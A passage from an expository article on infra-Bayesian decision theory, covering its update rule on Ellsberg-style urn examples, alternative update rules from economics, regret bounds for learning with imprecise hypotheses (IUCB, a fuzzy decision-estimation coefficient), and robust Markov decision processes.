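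The same holds in general. After the first two steps, an action's value under each a-measure is the value of what the action earns inside E plus the value of what the policy would have earned outside it. That sum is the value of the whole plan at the start, so the minimum over the set is the plan's original lower expectation. The third step subtracts the same number from every plan's value and divides by the same positive number, so the plans' ranking doesn't change.

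If the set contains a single probability distribution, the excluded branches add the same constant to every action's value. The third step removes this constant and leaves ordinary conditioning, so a Bayesian can forget the excluded branches. With several distributions, the constant differs between them, so it affects which distribution is worst for each action.

If yellow pays nothing, both constants are 0 and the third step multiplies the measures by three. The bet on red then has a value of 1 and the bet on black a value of 0. The bet on red can still lose. Its value of 1 means that, in the worst case, it contributes as much to the plan as a sure reward on "not yellow" would, since the worst case for the sure reward is an urn with no black balls.

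### What the agent has to remember

Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the observation. The infra-Bayesian rule also uses the agent's utility function and what its policy would have done on branches that did not occur, so the updated beliefs partly reflect what the agent cares about.

This is clearest when the agent has prior weights on several hypotheses. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference from the third step, where Bayes' rule would use the probability of the observation. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the original hypothesis about the urn and to a second hypothesis that the urn holds exactly 30 balls of each colour, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the differences are 1/3 and 2/3, and the weight of the original hypothesis falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If yellow pays 1, the differences are 1 and 2/3, and its weight rises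 to 3/5. Whether the evidence counts for or against the original hypothesis therefore depends on what yellow pays. The multiplier measures how much is at stake in the observed branch, which for a single distribution equals the branch's probability.

The difference can also be zero, and then the third step fails. Suppose only a black ball can pay, and the agent learns that the ball is black. Under the original hypothesis, Murphy's worst case is an urn without black balls, where nothing the agent does after seeing black has any effect. The hypothesis then loses all its weight, even though it allowed for a black ball, and the agent chooses using its other hypotheses. If the agent has no other hypotheses, it has no basis for choosing.

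An example from Kosoy and Appel shows why the agent must know what its policy does in situations other than the one it observes. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two games it is playing. The first pays 1 if the agent names the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says. After heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

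When the coin lands heads, the agent's best answer depends on what it would have said after tails. If it would have said "tails", the excluded branch contributes 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now gives totals of 1 and 0.25, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better guarantee. If it would have said "heads", the excluded branch contributes 0 and 0.25. The totals are then 0.5 and 0.25 for "heads", and 0 and 0.75 for "tails", so "heads" has the better guarantee.

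One can reasonably ask why the agent should defer to its earlier self. If the second game paid 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads, an agent that considered only the present branch would say "heads", which guarantees 0.1, while "tails" guarantees nothing. The original plan would still require "tails", because always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 and naming the correct side guarantees only 0.3. Kosoy replies that one could raise the same doubt about Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent to respect its old prior. Consistency with the plan matters if the earlier agent can bind the later one, or if a designer wants a guarantee that holds from the start, such as the regret bounds of learning theory.

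An agent that keeps to its original policy can still respond to evidence, because a policy can prescribe a different action after every observation. The agent only refuses to re-rank its options by a standard it adopted after making the plan. This is less attractive if its original hypotheses were badly chosen, since keeping to the policy preserves that mistake. Kosoy accepts that an agent may have reason to trust its future reasoning more than its current reasoning, for instance when it will have had time to carry out computations. She would treat the results of those computations as further evidence.

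The rule also makes the agent keep to plans whose benefit lies entirely in an excluded branch. Suppose Omega, the predictor from Gelb's example, tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $10. After heads, it pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. A Bayesian that conditions on tails counts only the $10 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can assign a different set of outcomes to each policy, so the excluded heads branch adds $50 to the value of paying and nothing to the value of refusing. The agent therefore pays, in line with updateless decision theory, which recommends choosing a whole policy at the outset and carrying it out.

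### Other ways to deal with the reversal

Economists had worked on the same problem for decades, and one of their approaches applies Bayes' rule to only some members of the set. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps the distributions that made the observation most probable. In the urn example, this leaves only the distribution with no yellow balls, which makes black twice as likely as red. Kovach (2021) considers this too severe, but conditioning every member lets the agent infer nothing about which members are plausible. He proposes an intermediate rule that discards distributions under which the observation's likelihood falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the event but not on what yellow would have paid, so this rule cannot preserve both plans in the urn example either.

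Hanany and Klibanoff let the plan determine which distributions the agent keeps. In a choice between two acts, the most inclusive of their consistent rules keeps every distribution under which the planned act is at least as good as the alternative, given the observation. If yellow pays 1 and the agent has planned to bet on black, it keeps the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. The following table compares the guarantees each rule gives in the urn example after the agent observes "not yellow".

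| Act | In advance | Condition every member | Maximum likelihood | Selection by plan | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, yellow pays 1 (f) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, yellow pays 1 (g) | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Red, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Black, yellow pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning every member reverses the plan when yellow pays 1, and maximum likelihood reverses it when yellow pays nothing. The last two rules keep both plans, but both require information beyond the observation.

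Another solution is to restrict which sets an agent may have. Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that conditioning every member is dynamically consistent if the set is rectangular, which means that Murphy's choice at one stage does not limit its choices at another. The urn's set is not rectangular, since the chance of yellow determines the odds between red and black. Every set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the urn, that set combines any chance of "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1 with any chance of red, given "not yellow", from 1/3 to 1. It therefore includes an urn in which every ball is red. Act g now guarantees 0 in advance and f guarantees 1/3, so the agent chooses f and never changes its mind, but it achieves this consistency by ignoring the fact that exactly 30 balls are red. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which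 information arrives, which the model fixes in advance.

Epstein and Schneider admit that dynamic consistency "may be limiting", but they argue that a theory without it cannot explain behaviour without specifying how the agent resolves the conflict between its earlier and later preferences. One way is for the agent to accept that its preferences will change and choose only among plans it will carry out. In the urn, an agent that conditions every member knows it will end up with f if the ball is not yellow. It can settle for a guarantee of 1/3, or give up some payoff to avoid the information or to bind itself to g. Planning this way is reasonable for a person who cannot control their later choices, but a designer who can choose an agent's update rule has no obvious reason to build in the conflict.

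Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments misstate the principle of dynamic consistency, and that a better statement removes its conflict with departures from expected utility.

### When credal sets are enough

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start, because it can look up each action and never needs to update. They are also enough if they are rectangular for the order in which the agent receives its observations, or if they have only one member.

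The more general sets are useful when an agent wants to replan partway through a history, its set is not rectangular, and the excluded branches matter to it. After the observation in the urn, one corner has total weight 1/3 and constant 2/3, while the other has total weight 1 and constant 0. A set of probability distributions cannot represent that difference. Hanany and Klibanoff give update rules that keep the chosen act optimal, but they also prove that no rule that produces a set of probability distributions can always preserve the ranking of all the available plans that agree on the excluded branches. The infra-Bayesian update preserves this ranking because it produces a set of a-measures.

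This generality makes the hypotheses harder to interpret. A credal set guarantees the same amount for every distribution in it, but the amount that a general infradistribution guarantees varies with the actual distribution. Kosoy suggests reading such a belief as a fuzzy property, which distributions can have to different degrees.

Kosoy has since played down the importance of the update rule. She has pointed out that a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler contains an equivalent rule, expressed through preferences between actions, which leaves the link to reinforcement learning as the theory's main novelty. A commenter suggested that the theory's guarantees had required sets general enough to have a good update rule. Kosoy was not sure this was true, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. Her work on such algorithms was leading her towards a class of hypotheses even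 narrower than credal sets, but other parts of her research programme seemed to favour wider classes, and she did not yet know how much generality the theory needs.

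## What the regret guarantees say and what has been proved

Kosoy and her co-authors have since studied how quickly an agent can learn to act well when its hypotheses are imprecise. Their setting, a bandit problem, is simpler than the general one. In each of N rounds, the agent picks an action, called an arm, observes an outcome, and computes its reward from the arm and the outcome by a known formula. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each arm. The agent knows the class of possible hypotheses but not which of them are true.

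### Maximin regret

An environment is consistent with h if, whatever has happened so far, the outcome of picking any arm has a distribution in the set that h assigns to that arm. This distribution may change from round to round within the set, and it may depend on everything the agent has done. A hypothesis is true if the actual environment is consistent with it.

Let V(h) be the lower expected reward of the best arm under h. The agent's maximin regret on h over N rounds is

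N × V(h) − (the agent's expected total reward),

where the reward is the one the agent earns in whichever consistent environment is worst for its policy. The benchmark is thus an agent that knows h but not what Murphy will do. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than N, because its average reward per round then approaches V(h) or exceeds it. If every credal set contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary regret of a bandit problem.

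Suppose that the even bits of a sequence are always 1 and the odd bits are arbitrary, and that the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. An agent that knows this can guess 1 for every even bit and toss a coin for every odd one. It earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

points per bit on average, as long as the odd bits do not depend on its coin. No policy can guarantee more, because the odd bits might themselves be fair coin tosses. Without a private coin the agent can guarantee only 0.5, since Murphy can make every odd guess wrong. In Kosoy's model, Murphy sees the arm before choosing a distribution, so the coin has to be part of the arm. An arm is then a probability of guessing 1, and Murphy sees the probability but not the toss.

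A learner with low maximin regret on this hypothesis earns close to 0.75 points per bit in the long run, however complicated the odd bits are. A classical guarantee does not cover sequences outside the agent's hypothesis class. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which a classical learner guesses every bit of such a sequence wrong, even though every fourth bit is easy to predict. Low maximin regret on a hypothesis about those bits alone would guarantee 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 points per bit.

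An agent can meet this benchmark while missing an obvious pattern. If the odd bits all turn out to be 0, always guessing 0 for odd bits and 1 for even bits would earn a full point per bit, but an agent that earns 0.75 still has no maximin regret on the hypothesis about even bits. Work on adversarial environments usually compares the learner with the best fixed arm in hindsight. That benchmark is always at least as demanding, because the maximin arm earns V(h) or more on average in every consistent environment, and the best fixed arm earns at least as much.

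There are two reasons to accept the weaker benchmark. First, when there are infinitely many arms, the known methods for matching the best arm in hindsight require the reward to vary regularly from arm to arm. Kosoy's traffic example does not meet this requirement, because drivers might change their habits abruptly when a red light passes a certain length. Second, the stronger benchmark can be unattainable when each round involves a series of decisions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of such problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the series.

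### When several hypotheses are true

Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, whereas complete descriptions exclude one another. If the even bits are all 1 and the odd bits are all 0, then the hypothesis that the even bits are 1, the hypothesis that the odd bits are 0, and their conjunction are all true. The first two each have a value of 0.75 per bit, and the conjunction has a value of 1. A learner with low regret on all three must earn close to 1 per bit.

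For every true hypothesis h, the agent's average reward is at least V(h) minus its regret on h divided by N. An agent with low regret on the whole class therefore earns an average reward close to or above the highest value that any true hypothesis in the class guarantees. Appel and Kosoy note that such an agent will exploit an environment that is not hostile, if some hypothesis in the class describes what makes it favourable.

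The guarantee doesn't require the agent to combine what it knows, so whoever designs the class has to include the useful combinations. Suppose the class contains the claims about even and odd bits but not their conjunction. An agent could rely on the claim about even bits, guess the odd bits by tossing a coin, and switch to the claim about odd bits only if an even bit turned out to be 0. It would have low regret on both hypotheses but earn only 0.75 when both are true.

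### Optimism between hypotheses

Kosoy's 2024 thesis presents an algorithm called IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"). It extends a standard bandit method that assigns each arm an optimistic estimate of its reward and plays the arm with the highest estimate. The agent then either does as well as it could, because the estimate was accurate, or learns something that lowers the estimate.

One of her examples is a doctor who chooses the doses of several drugs each month and then observes which of three symptoms, A, B and C, the patient has. Earlier research has established how the doses affect A, except for one number that differs between patients. For C, four such numbers are unknown, one for each combination of A and B being present or absent. B may depend on the patient's history in ways that nobody understands. A hypothesis gives values for the five numbers and leaves B unconstrained.

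IUCB works as follows:

1. Keep a confidence set of the hypotheses that the evidence has not eliminated. At the start, it contains the whole class.
2. Pick the most favourable hypothesis in the set, meaning the one with the highest V(h).
3. Find the maximin arm of that hypothesis. For the doctor, this is the treatment with the best expected result if symptom B behaves as badly as possible.
4. Play this arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average can narrow the confidence set substantially.
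5. Eliminate the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and return to step 2.

Steps 4 and 5 use distance to measure how well a hypothesis fits the average outcome. Each hypothesis is a point in a vector space of dimension D_Z, and the points that fit a given average outcome exactly form a flat subspace. After τ repetitions of the arm, the algorithm finds the hypothesis in the confidence set that is farthest from this subspace. It stops repeating the arm once that distance reaches 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ, where η is a tolerance for noise, and keeps only the hypotheses within η/√τ of the subspace. Each elimination therefore reduces the greatest distance by a factor of at least 2(D_Z + 1). The tolerance η is large enough that the algorithm is very unlikely to eliminate a true hypothesis.

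A version without noise shows why this works. Suppose each hypothesis is a vector of D numbers, and each arm and its outcome together give linear equations that the vector must satisfy. The agent picks the remaining hypothesis h with the highest maximin value V(h) and plays its maximin arm, which yields at least V(h) if h is true. If the reward is at least V(h), the agent has lost nothing relative to the value of any true hypothesis, because every true hypothesis is still in the set and none has a value above V(h). If the reward is below V(h), h is false, and the equations eliminate it and confine the remaining hypotheses to a space of lower dimension. The dimension can fall at most D times, so the agent makes at most D mistakes.

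The agent may never find out which hypothesis is true, and it does not need to. If symptom B never occurs, the doctor never learns how the drugs affect symptom C when B is present, but not knowing this never affects the patient. Kosoy and Pathak likewise note that their algorithm does not have to learn about possibilities that the adversary never uses.

IUCB is therefore optimistic when it chooses between hypotheses and pessimistic only about what each hypothesis leaves open. Pessimism at both levels would stop the agent from learning. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Under one hypothesis, a second arm gives at least 0.8 on average, and under another, it gives at least 0.2. An agent that applied maximin to both hypotheses together would always choose the first arm. If the second arm's average reward is 0.8, this agent gets 0.3 less per round on average than it could, and never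 finds out. An optimistic agent tries the second arm, stays with it if it gives 0.8 on average, and otherwise returns to the first arm after a limited loss.

An agent of this kind will try anything that looks good under a hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. This is reasonable when a bad trial wastes only a few rounds, but dangerous when the trial could be a trap, a mistake from which the agent cannot recover. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of traps.

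IUCB does not weight its hypotheses, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent described earlier uses a prior to average their lower expectations. The two approaches are compatible. Suppose every hypothesis in a finite class has positive weight and some policy has low regret on all of them. The policy that is best by the weighted average has a weighted average regret no higher than the first policy's. Because regret is never negative, its regret on any one hypothesis is at most its weighted average regret divided by that hypothesis's weight. So if the first policy's regret per round tends to zero on every hypothesis, the second's does too. An agent with a prior will therefore also explore if the horizon is long enough for exploration to be worthwhile, but it may be slow to learn a hypothesis to which it gave little weight.

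### How large the bound is

Kosoy proves that IUCB's maximin regret, on any true hypothesis in the class, is at most of the order of

R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term that does not grow with √N. The symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The number of rounds |
| D_Z | The dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses |
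| D_W | The number of independent linear equations that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome |
| R | The largest size of a hypothesis, in a norm that reflects how strongly the equations depend on it across all the arms |
| S | The smallest "sine" of the angle at which the solutions of a hypothesis's equations meet the boundary of the outcome set |

As is usual for bandits, regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√N, so the agent needs four times as many rounds to halve it. The number of arms does not appear in the bound, because IUCB only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

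The sine matters because the agent observes averages that satisfy the equations only approximately. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis says that the expected outcome lies on a certain line. If the line passes through the centre, it crosses the edge of the disc at a right angle and the sine is 1. An average close to the line is then close to an outcome that the hypothesis allows. If the line passes at a distance of 0.99 from the centre, it meets the edge at a shallow angle and the sine is about 0.14. An average very close to the line can then be about seven times as far from the nearest allowed outcome as it is from the line, so the bound is about seven times as large. If the line only touches the disc, the sine is 0 and the bound is infinite.

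R behaves like the condition number of a matrix, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. R and S are both moderate in many natural problems. When a hypothesis fixes some conditional probabilities in a sequence of n events and leaves others open, as in the medical example, S is 1 and R is at most 4n.

Even then, the bound can be very loose. The medical example has three symptoms, so R is at most 12. The formal model uses two coordinates and one equation for each of the five unknown numbers, so D_Z is 10 and D_W is 5. If R is 12, the bound without its constants and logarithms is about 4,600 × √N. Rewards in this model lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2 per round, and the bound is uninformative until N exceeds about five million months. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

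Kosoy also proves a much slower rate of growth for classes with a positive gap. The regret is then at most of the order of

R² × S⁻² × D_W^(5/3) × D_Z⁴ × (ln N) / g,

up to lower-order factors, where g is the gap. In a classical bandit problem, the gap is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the next best. Here it concerns two hypotheses, one of them true and the other at least as favourable. If the favourable one recommends an arm that is not optimal under the true one, the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for this arm must be at least g apart. No average can then fit both, and the agent soon detects its mistake. A sufficient condition is that, under every hypothesis, the worst case for the best arm is better by g than the best case for any arm that is not optimal. That is demanding, since it leaves little room for Knightian uncertainty to affect the choice.

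Kosoy's lower bounds show that any regret bound that uses D_Z, R and S and grows as √N must increase at least in proportion to D_Z, at least as fast as the cube root of R, and almost as fast as the square root of 1/S. The proved upper bound increases as D_Z², R and 1/S, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide. Kosoy did not know whether D_W has to appear at all. The theorem bounds only the expected regret, and the agent must know N in advance to set η.

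### Hypotheses that only state a minimum

IUCB's hypotheses consist of equations, which fix some averages exactly and leave others open. Partial claims are often more natural as inequalities, for example that a treatment works at least 60% of the time. Kosoy excludes inequalities, and one of her lower bounds shows that the general case is hard.

The theorem concerns a family of hypotheses about outcomes in a space of dimension D. In the limit, each hypothesis is an inequality that confines the expected outcome to one side of a plane through a ball. Any learner then has regret of at least order N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is √N for D = 5, N^0.8 for D = 11 and N^0.98 for D = 101. No regret bound with a fixed exponent below 1 holds for every dimension, even though the number of parameters grows only in proportion to D.

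A simplified version shows where the exponent comes from. Let arms and hypotheses both be unit vectors in D-dimensional space. Under hypothesis h, arm a gives a reward of at least the inner product h · a. This bound is 1 when a = h and falls as the angle between them grows, so every hypothesis has a value of 1 and its maximin arm is a = h. The agent observes only its reward.

If h is true, Murphy's best strategy is to give a reward of 1 − ε for every arm where h guarantees less than that. When the agent tries an arm and receives 1 − ε, it can eliminate only the hypotheses that guaranteed more for that arm, which are those whose directions lie within √(2ε) of it. The agent therefore has to search the sphere of directions one small patch at a time, losing ε in each round. The number of patches is of the order of (1/ε)^((D−1)/2), and it exceeds two billion for D = 11 and ε = 0.01.

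If Murphy knows N, it can make ε just small enough to give about N patches, which makes ε about N^(−2/(D−1)). The total loss is then about N × ε, or N^((D−3)/(D−1)), the same exponent as in the theorem. An equation fixing the reward of arm a at exactly h · a would have prevented this, because Murphy could not then give a reward of 1 − ε everywhere, and each reward would rule out all but a thin slice of directions.

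According to Kosoy, simple examples in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor bounds for similar reasons, though she does not give the full argument. She notes that some of these hypotheses can be kept by treating powers of the reward as further observations and stating equations about their averages. For instance, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the equation "the average squared reward is 0.25" guarantees an average reward of at least 0.25 and allows any value up to 0.5.

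The difficulty comes from having many arms. With K arms, the agent can use an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits, whose regret against the best fixed arm is of order √(KN). Its maximin regret is no higher, whatever form the hypotheses take. A cautious agent can therefore learn minimum guarantees for a short list of options, but it may not be able to do so efficiently for a large space of plans.

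### Measuring how hard a class is to learn

IUCB applies only to hypotheses with a particular linear form. Appel and Kosoy look for a measure of difficulty that applies to any class of hypotheses. They start from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for hypotheses that assign each action a single distribution.

The coefficient measures a trade-off between earning reward and learning. Suppose the agent has a forecast of what each action would produce, and some of its hypotheses almost agree with the forecast. Data from the agent's actions will not easily separate these hypotheses, so the agent needs to choose actions that earn nearly the best possible reward under each of them. The coefficient is the shortfall in reward under the worst hypothesis that the agent could not easily distinguish from the forecast, when the agent chooses its action probabilities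 to make that shortfall as small as possible. If the coefficient shrinks quickly as the forecast improves, the class of hypotheses is easy to learn.

Partial hypotheses require a different notion of agreement. If a hypothesis gives heads a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 doesn't conflict with it. For two credal sets K and K′, Appel and Kosoy define the distance from K to K′ as the greatest distance from any member of K to its nearest member of K′:

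D(K → K′) = max over P in K of min over Q in K′ of D(P, Q).

This distance is 0 when K lies inside K′. It is asymmetric, since the distance from the single forecast of 0.5 to the interval is 0, while the distance from the interval to the forecast is about 0.15. The underlying D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, which compares the square roots of their probabilities.

Appel and Kosoy also change how the shortfall is calculated. They subtract the reward that the forecast predicts from V(h), because a hypothesis gives only a worst-case reward and the agent does not know how the environment will actually behave. Finally, they soften the boundary between hypotheses that agree with the forecast and those that do not. A strict cut-off would ignore every hypothesis beyond it, and the authors found that they could then prove nothing about the agent's regret if the true hypothesis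 was among those. Their fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient lets an adversary spread a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses. The agent chooses its probabilities for the actions to minimize

the weighted average of V(h) − (the reward that the forecast predicts for the action),

while the adversary chooses weights to maximize it, subject to the condition that

the weighted average of D²(forecast → h) is at most ε².

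A hypothesis whose squared distance from the forecast is 2ε² can still receive a weight of one half, in which case it contributes half of its regret. For a given ε, the coefficient of a class is the largest value over all forecasts.

The accompanying algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, reduces the problem of acting well to one of forecasting well. In each round, a separate estimator forecasts the outcome of every action. The algorithm computes the probabilities that achieve the minimum above, draws an action from them and passes the outcome to the estimator. It also drops any hypothesis from which the forecasts have differed too much in total. The regret over N rounds is at most

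2N × (the coefficient at ε) + α + 2Nδ, with ε = √(β/N).

Here β limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and any true hypothesis, α limits the total amount by which the forecasts overstate the agent's reward, and each limit may fail with probability δ.

In the classical theory, accurate forecasts cannot overstate the reward by much, so α needs no separate treatment. With partial hypotheses, a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be much too high. For example, suppose a true hypothesis requires only that an arm pay at least 0.7. If the arm always pays 0.8 and the estimator always forecasts 0.9, the forecast agrees perfectly with the hypothesis but overstates the reward by 0.1.

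Appel and Kosoy's estimator prevents this by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts differ from it. A separate, pessimistic bettor makes money if the forecasts overstate the reward. The estimator sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can own more than that total, so none can keep winning forever, and the forecasts can't keep differing from a true hypothesis or keep overstating the reward. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.01), or about 12, however many rounds there are. The post announcing the paper, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, emphasizes the close connection with Garrabrant induction, which uses a similar market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

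Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. It is weaker than the classical lower bound, and there is a clear gap between it and the upper bound even if we ignore the regret due to estimation.

| How the coefficient shrinks | Regret the algorithm achieves | Regret no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| As ε | N^(1/2) | The theorem gives no bound |
| As ε^(1/2) | N^(3/4) | N^(1/2) |
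| As ε^(1/3) | N^(5/6) | N^(3/4) |

Together, the two bounds help determine whether an algorithm can keep its regret below N^a for some fixed a < 1. No algorithm can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. Such an algorithm does exist if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and there is a good enough estimator.

For the linear problems that IUCB handles, the general method replaces D_Z² with D_Z, which matches the classical theory of linear bandits. The medical example has finitely many outcomes, as the theorem assumes, and there the bound becomes informative after tens of thousands of months instead of millions.

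### Problems with several steps

In a bandit problem, the arm that the agent plays in one round does not change what it can do in the next. Appel and Kosoy extend their results to robust Markov decision processes, in which each state-action pair has a set of possible transition distributions. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and divide the agent's experience into T episodes of H steps each. Each episode counts as one round of the bandit problem. The arm is the policy that the agent follows during the episode, and the outcome is the resulting series of states, actions and rewards.

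Let S now stand for the number of states and A for the number of actions. Up to logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bound on regret is

H × √(S³ × A × T),

while the best earlier bound was

H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3).

The new bound grows as T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3), so it is smaller when there are enough episodes. But Appel and Kosoy assume the problem is 1-bounded, which means that for some permitted behaviour of the environment, the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode is at most 1. The earlier work does not assume this, which explains one of the two factors of H in its bound. If that factor is removed from the earlier bound, the new one is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The improvement matters mainly because it shows that the ordinary √T rate is possible in robust problems of this kind.

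The proof also qualifies the negative result about inequalities. Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a simpler one that is true whenever the original is. The simpler hypothesis has one recommended action for each state and time step, and constrains only the outcome of that action. If the agent takes it, the expected value of the reward plus some function of the next state is at least a certain number. These constraints are inequalities, but with finitely many states and actions the agent can still learn them at the √T rate.

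Episodes also make the problem much safer. Every episode starts from the same state, so even the worst mistake can ruin at most the rest of that episode. Murphy can remember earlier episodes and adapt to the agent's behaviour, but a mistake cannot permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. An agent that acts in one continuous history lacks this protection, and neither bound covers it.

### Efficient algorithms

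All of these bounds count rounds of experience and ignore computing time. Kosoy did not analyse how long IUCB takes to find the most favourable hypothesis, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for episodes is not efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. Such an algorithm exists for zero-sum games, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves, and an agent cannot observe Murphy's choice of distribution.

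In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for a class of these problems. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis imposes a fixed number of linear equations on the arm and the expected outcome. The equations must also avoid the shallow angles that make the sine small. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. Only those factors could be improved, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, which have long been known to have a lower bound of order √N.

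Kosoy and Pathak's definition of efficiency requires regret to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times N^(1−c), for some fixed c above zero. If regret only had to grow more slowly than N, a learner that needs exponential time could qualify by postponing its calculations until so many rounds had passed that the time looked polynomial by comparison.

A simpler algorithm, with regret of the order of N^(2/3), is optimistic in a different way from IUCB. Whereas IUCB starts with every hypothesis and eliminates the bad ones, this algorithm starts by treating almost no outcomes as possible and adds more. It represents the possible outcomes by an ellipsoid in the space of arms and average outcomes, and plays one arm throughout each block of rounds. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the algorithm plays that arm to find one. Otherwise, it plays the arm whose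 worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. These worst cases are optimistic because the ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that Murphy has not yet used. If the average outcome of a block lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a logarithmic number of enlargements.

The efficient case is narrow, and Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of it are NP-hard. These have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The example of the patient with three symptoms does not fit their model as it stands, because its outcomes are combinations of symptoms and the set of distributions over them is a simplex, not a ball.

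## Robust Markov decision processes and what infra-Bayesianism adds

The robust Markov decision processes in Appel and Kosoy's regret bound are much older than infra-Bayesianism. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces them to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Researchers in this field also look for the policy with the best worst case, and they have found fast ways to compute it. But most of them assume that the agent knows in advance which distributions are possible.

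### From one transition law to a set of laws

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The next state depends on the current state and action but on nothing earlier. The full table of probabilities P is the transition law. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the agent maximizes the expected value of

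r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward from the first step, r₁ from the second, and so on.

Let v(s) be the most that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The Bellman equation expresses it through the values of the possible next states:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum runs over s′. An agent that takes a maximizing action in every state acts optimally, and it needs neither memory nor randomization.

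A robust MDP replaces the transition law with a set of possible laws. The agent chooses the policy that does best when Murphy picks the law that is worst for that policy. In the usual version, each state and action has its own credal set K(s, a), and Murphy's choice from one set does not restrict its choices from the others. This condition is called rectangularity. Grand-Clément credits the model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

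### The robust Bellman equation

Under rectangularity, the agent's guarantee satisfies a Bellman equation with one extra minimum:

v(s) = max over a of min over P in K(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes Murphy's part in this equation as a local optimization problem, because it involves only the current state and action.

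The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at v differ by at most d in every state, inserting each into the right side gives results that differ by at most γd. This is because the rewards are the same in both, and averaging over next states, taking a minimum or taking a maximum cannot widen the difference. In robust value iteration, an agent starts from any guess and applies the right side repeatedly, and each pass shrinks the largest possible error by a factor of γ.

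The solution v(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can guarantee from state s. If the agent always takes the maximizing action, then whatever distribution Murphy picks from K(s, a), the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state averages at least v(s). The same holds at every later state, so the agent's expected total reward is at least v(s). If Murphy always picks the minimizing distribution, the same sum averages at most v(s) whichever action the agent takes, so no policy has an expected total reward above v(s), even one that remembers the whole history. This second step needs rectangularity, because Murphy must be able to use the minimizing distribution for every state and action at once.

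Murphy's minimizing distributions together form a single transition law, and the robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for that law. This law is the sequential version of the least favourable distribution in the urn problems.

In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave the name s-rectangularity to a weaker condition, under which Murphy's choices are independent between states but can be linked across the actions within a state. In the unknown urn, betting on red and betting on black are two actions in one state. Under s-rectangularity, both bets can share one chance of red, so tossing a coin to choose between them protects the agent. Under full rectangularity, Murphy can pick a different chance of red against each bet, as if it could see how the coin landed, so the toss gives no protection.

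### When Murphy's choices are linked

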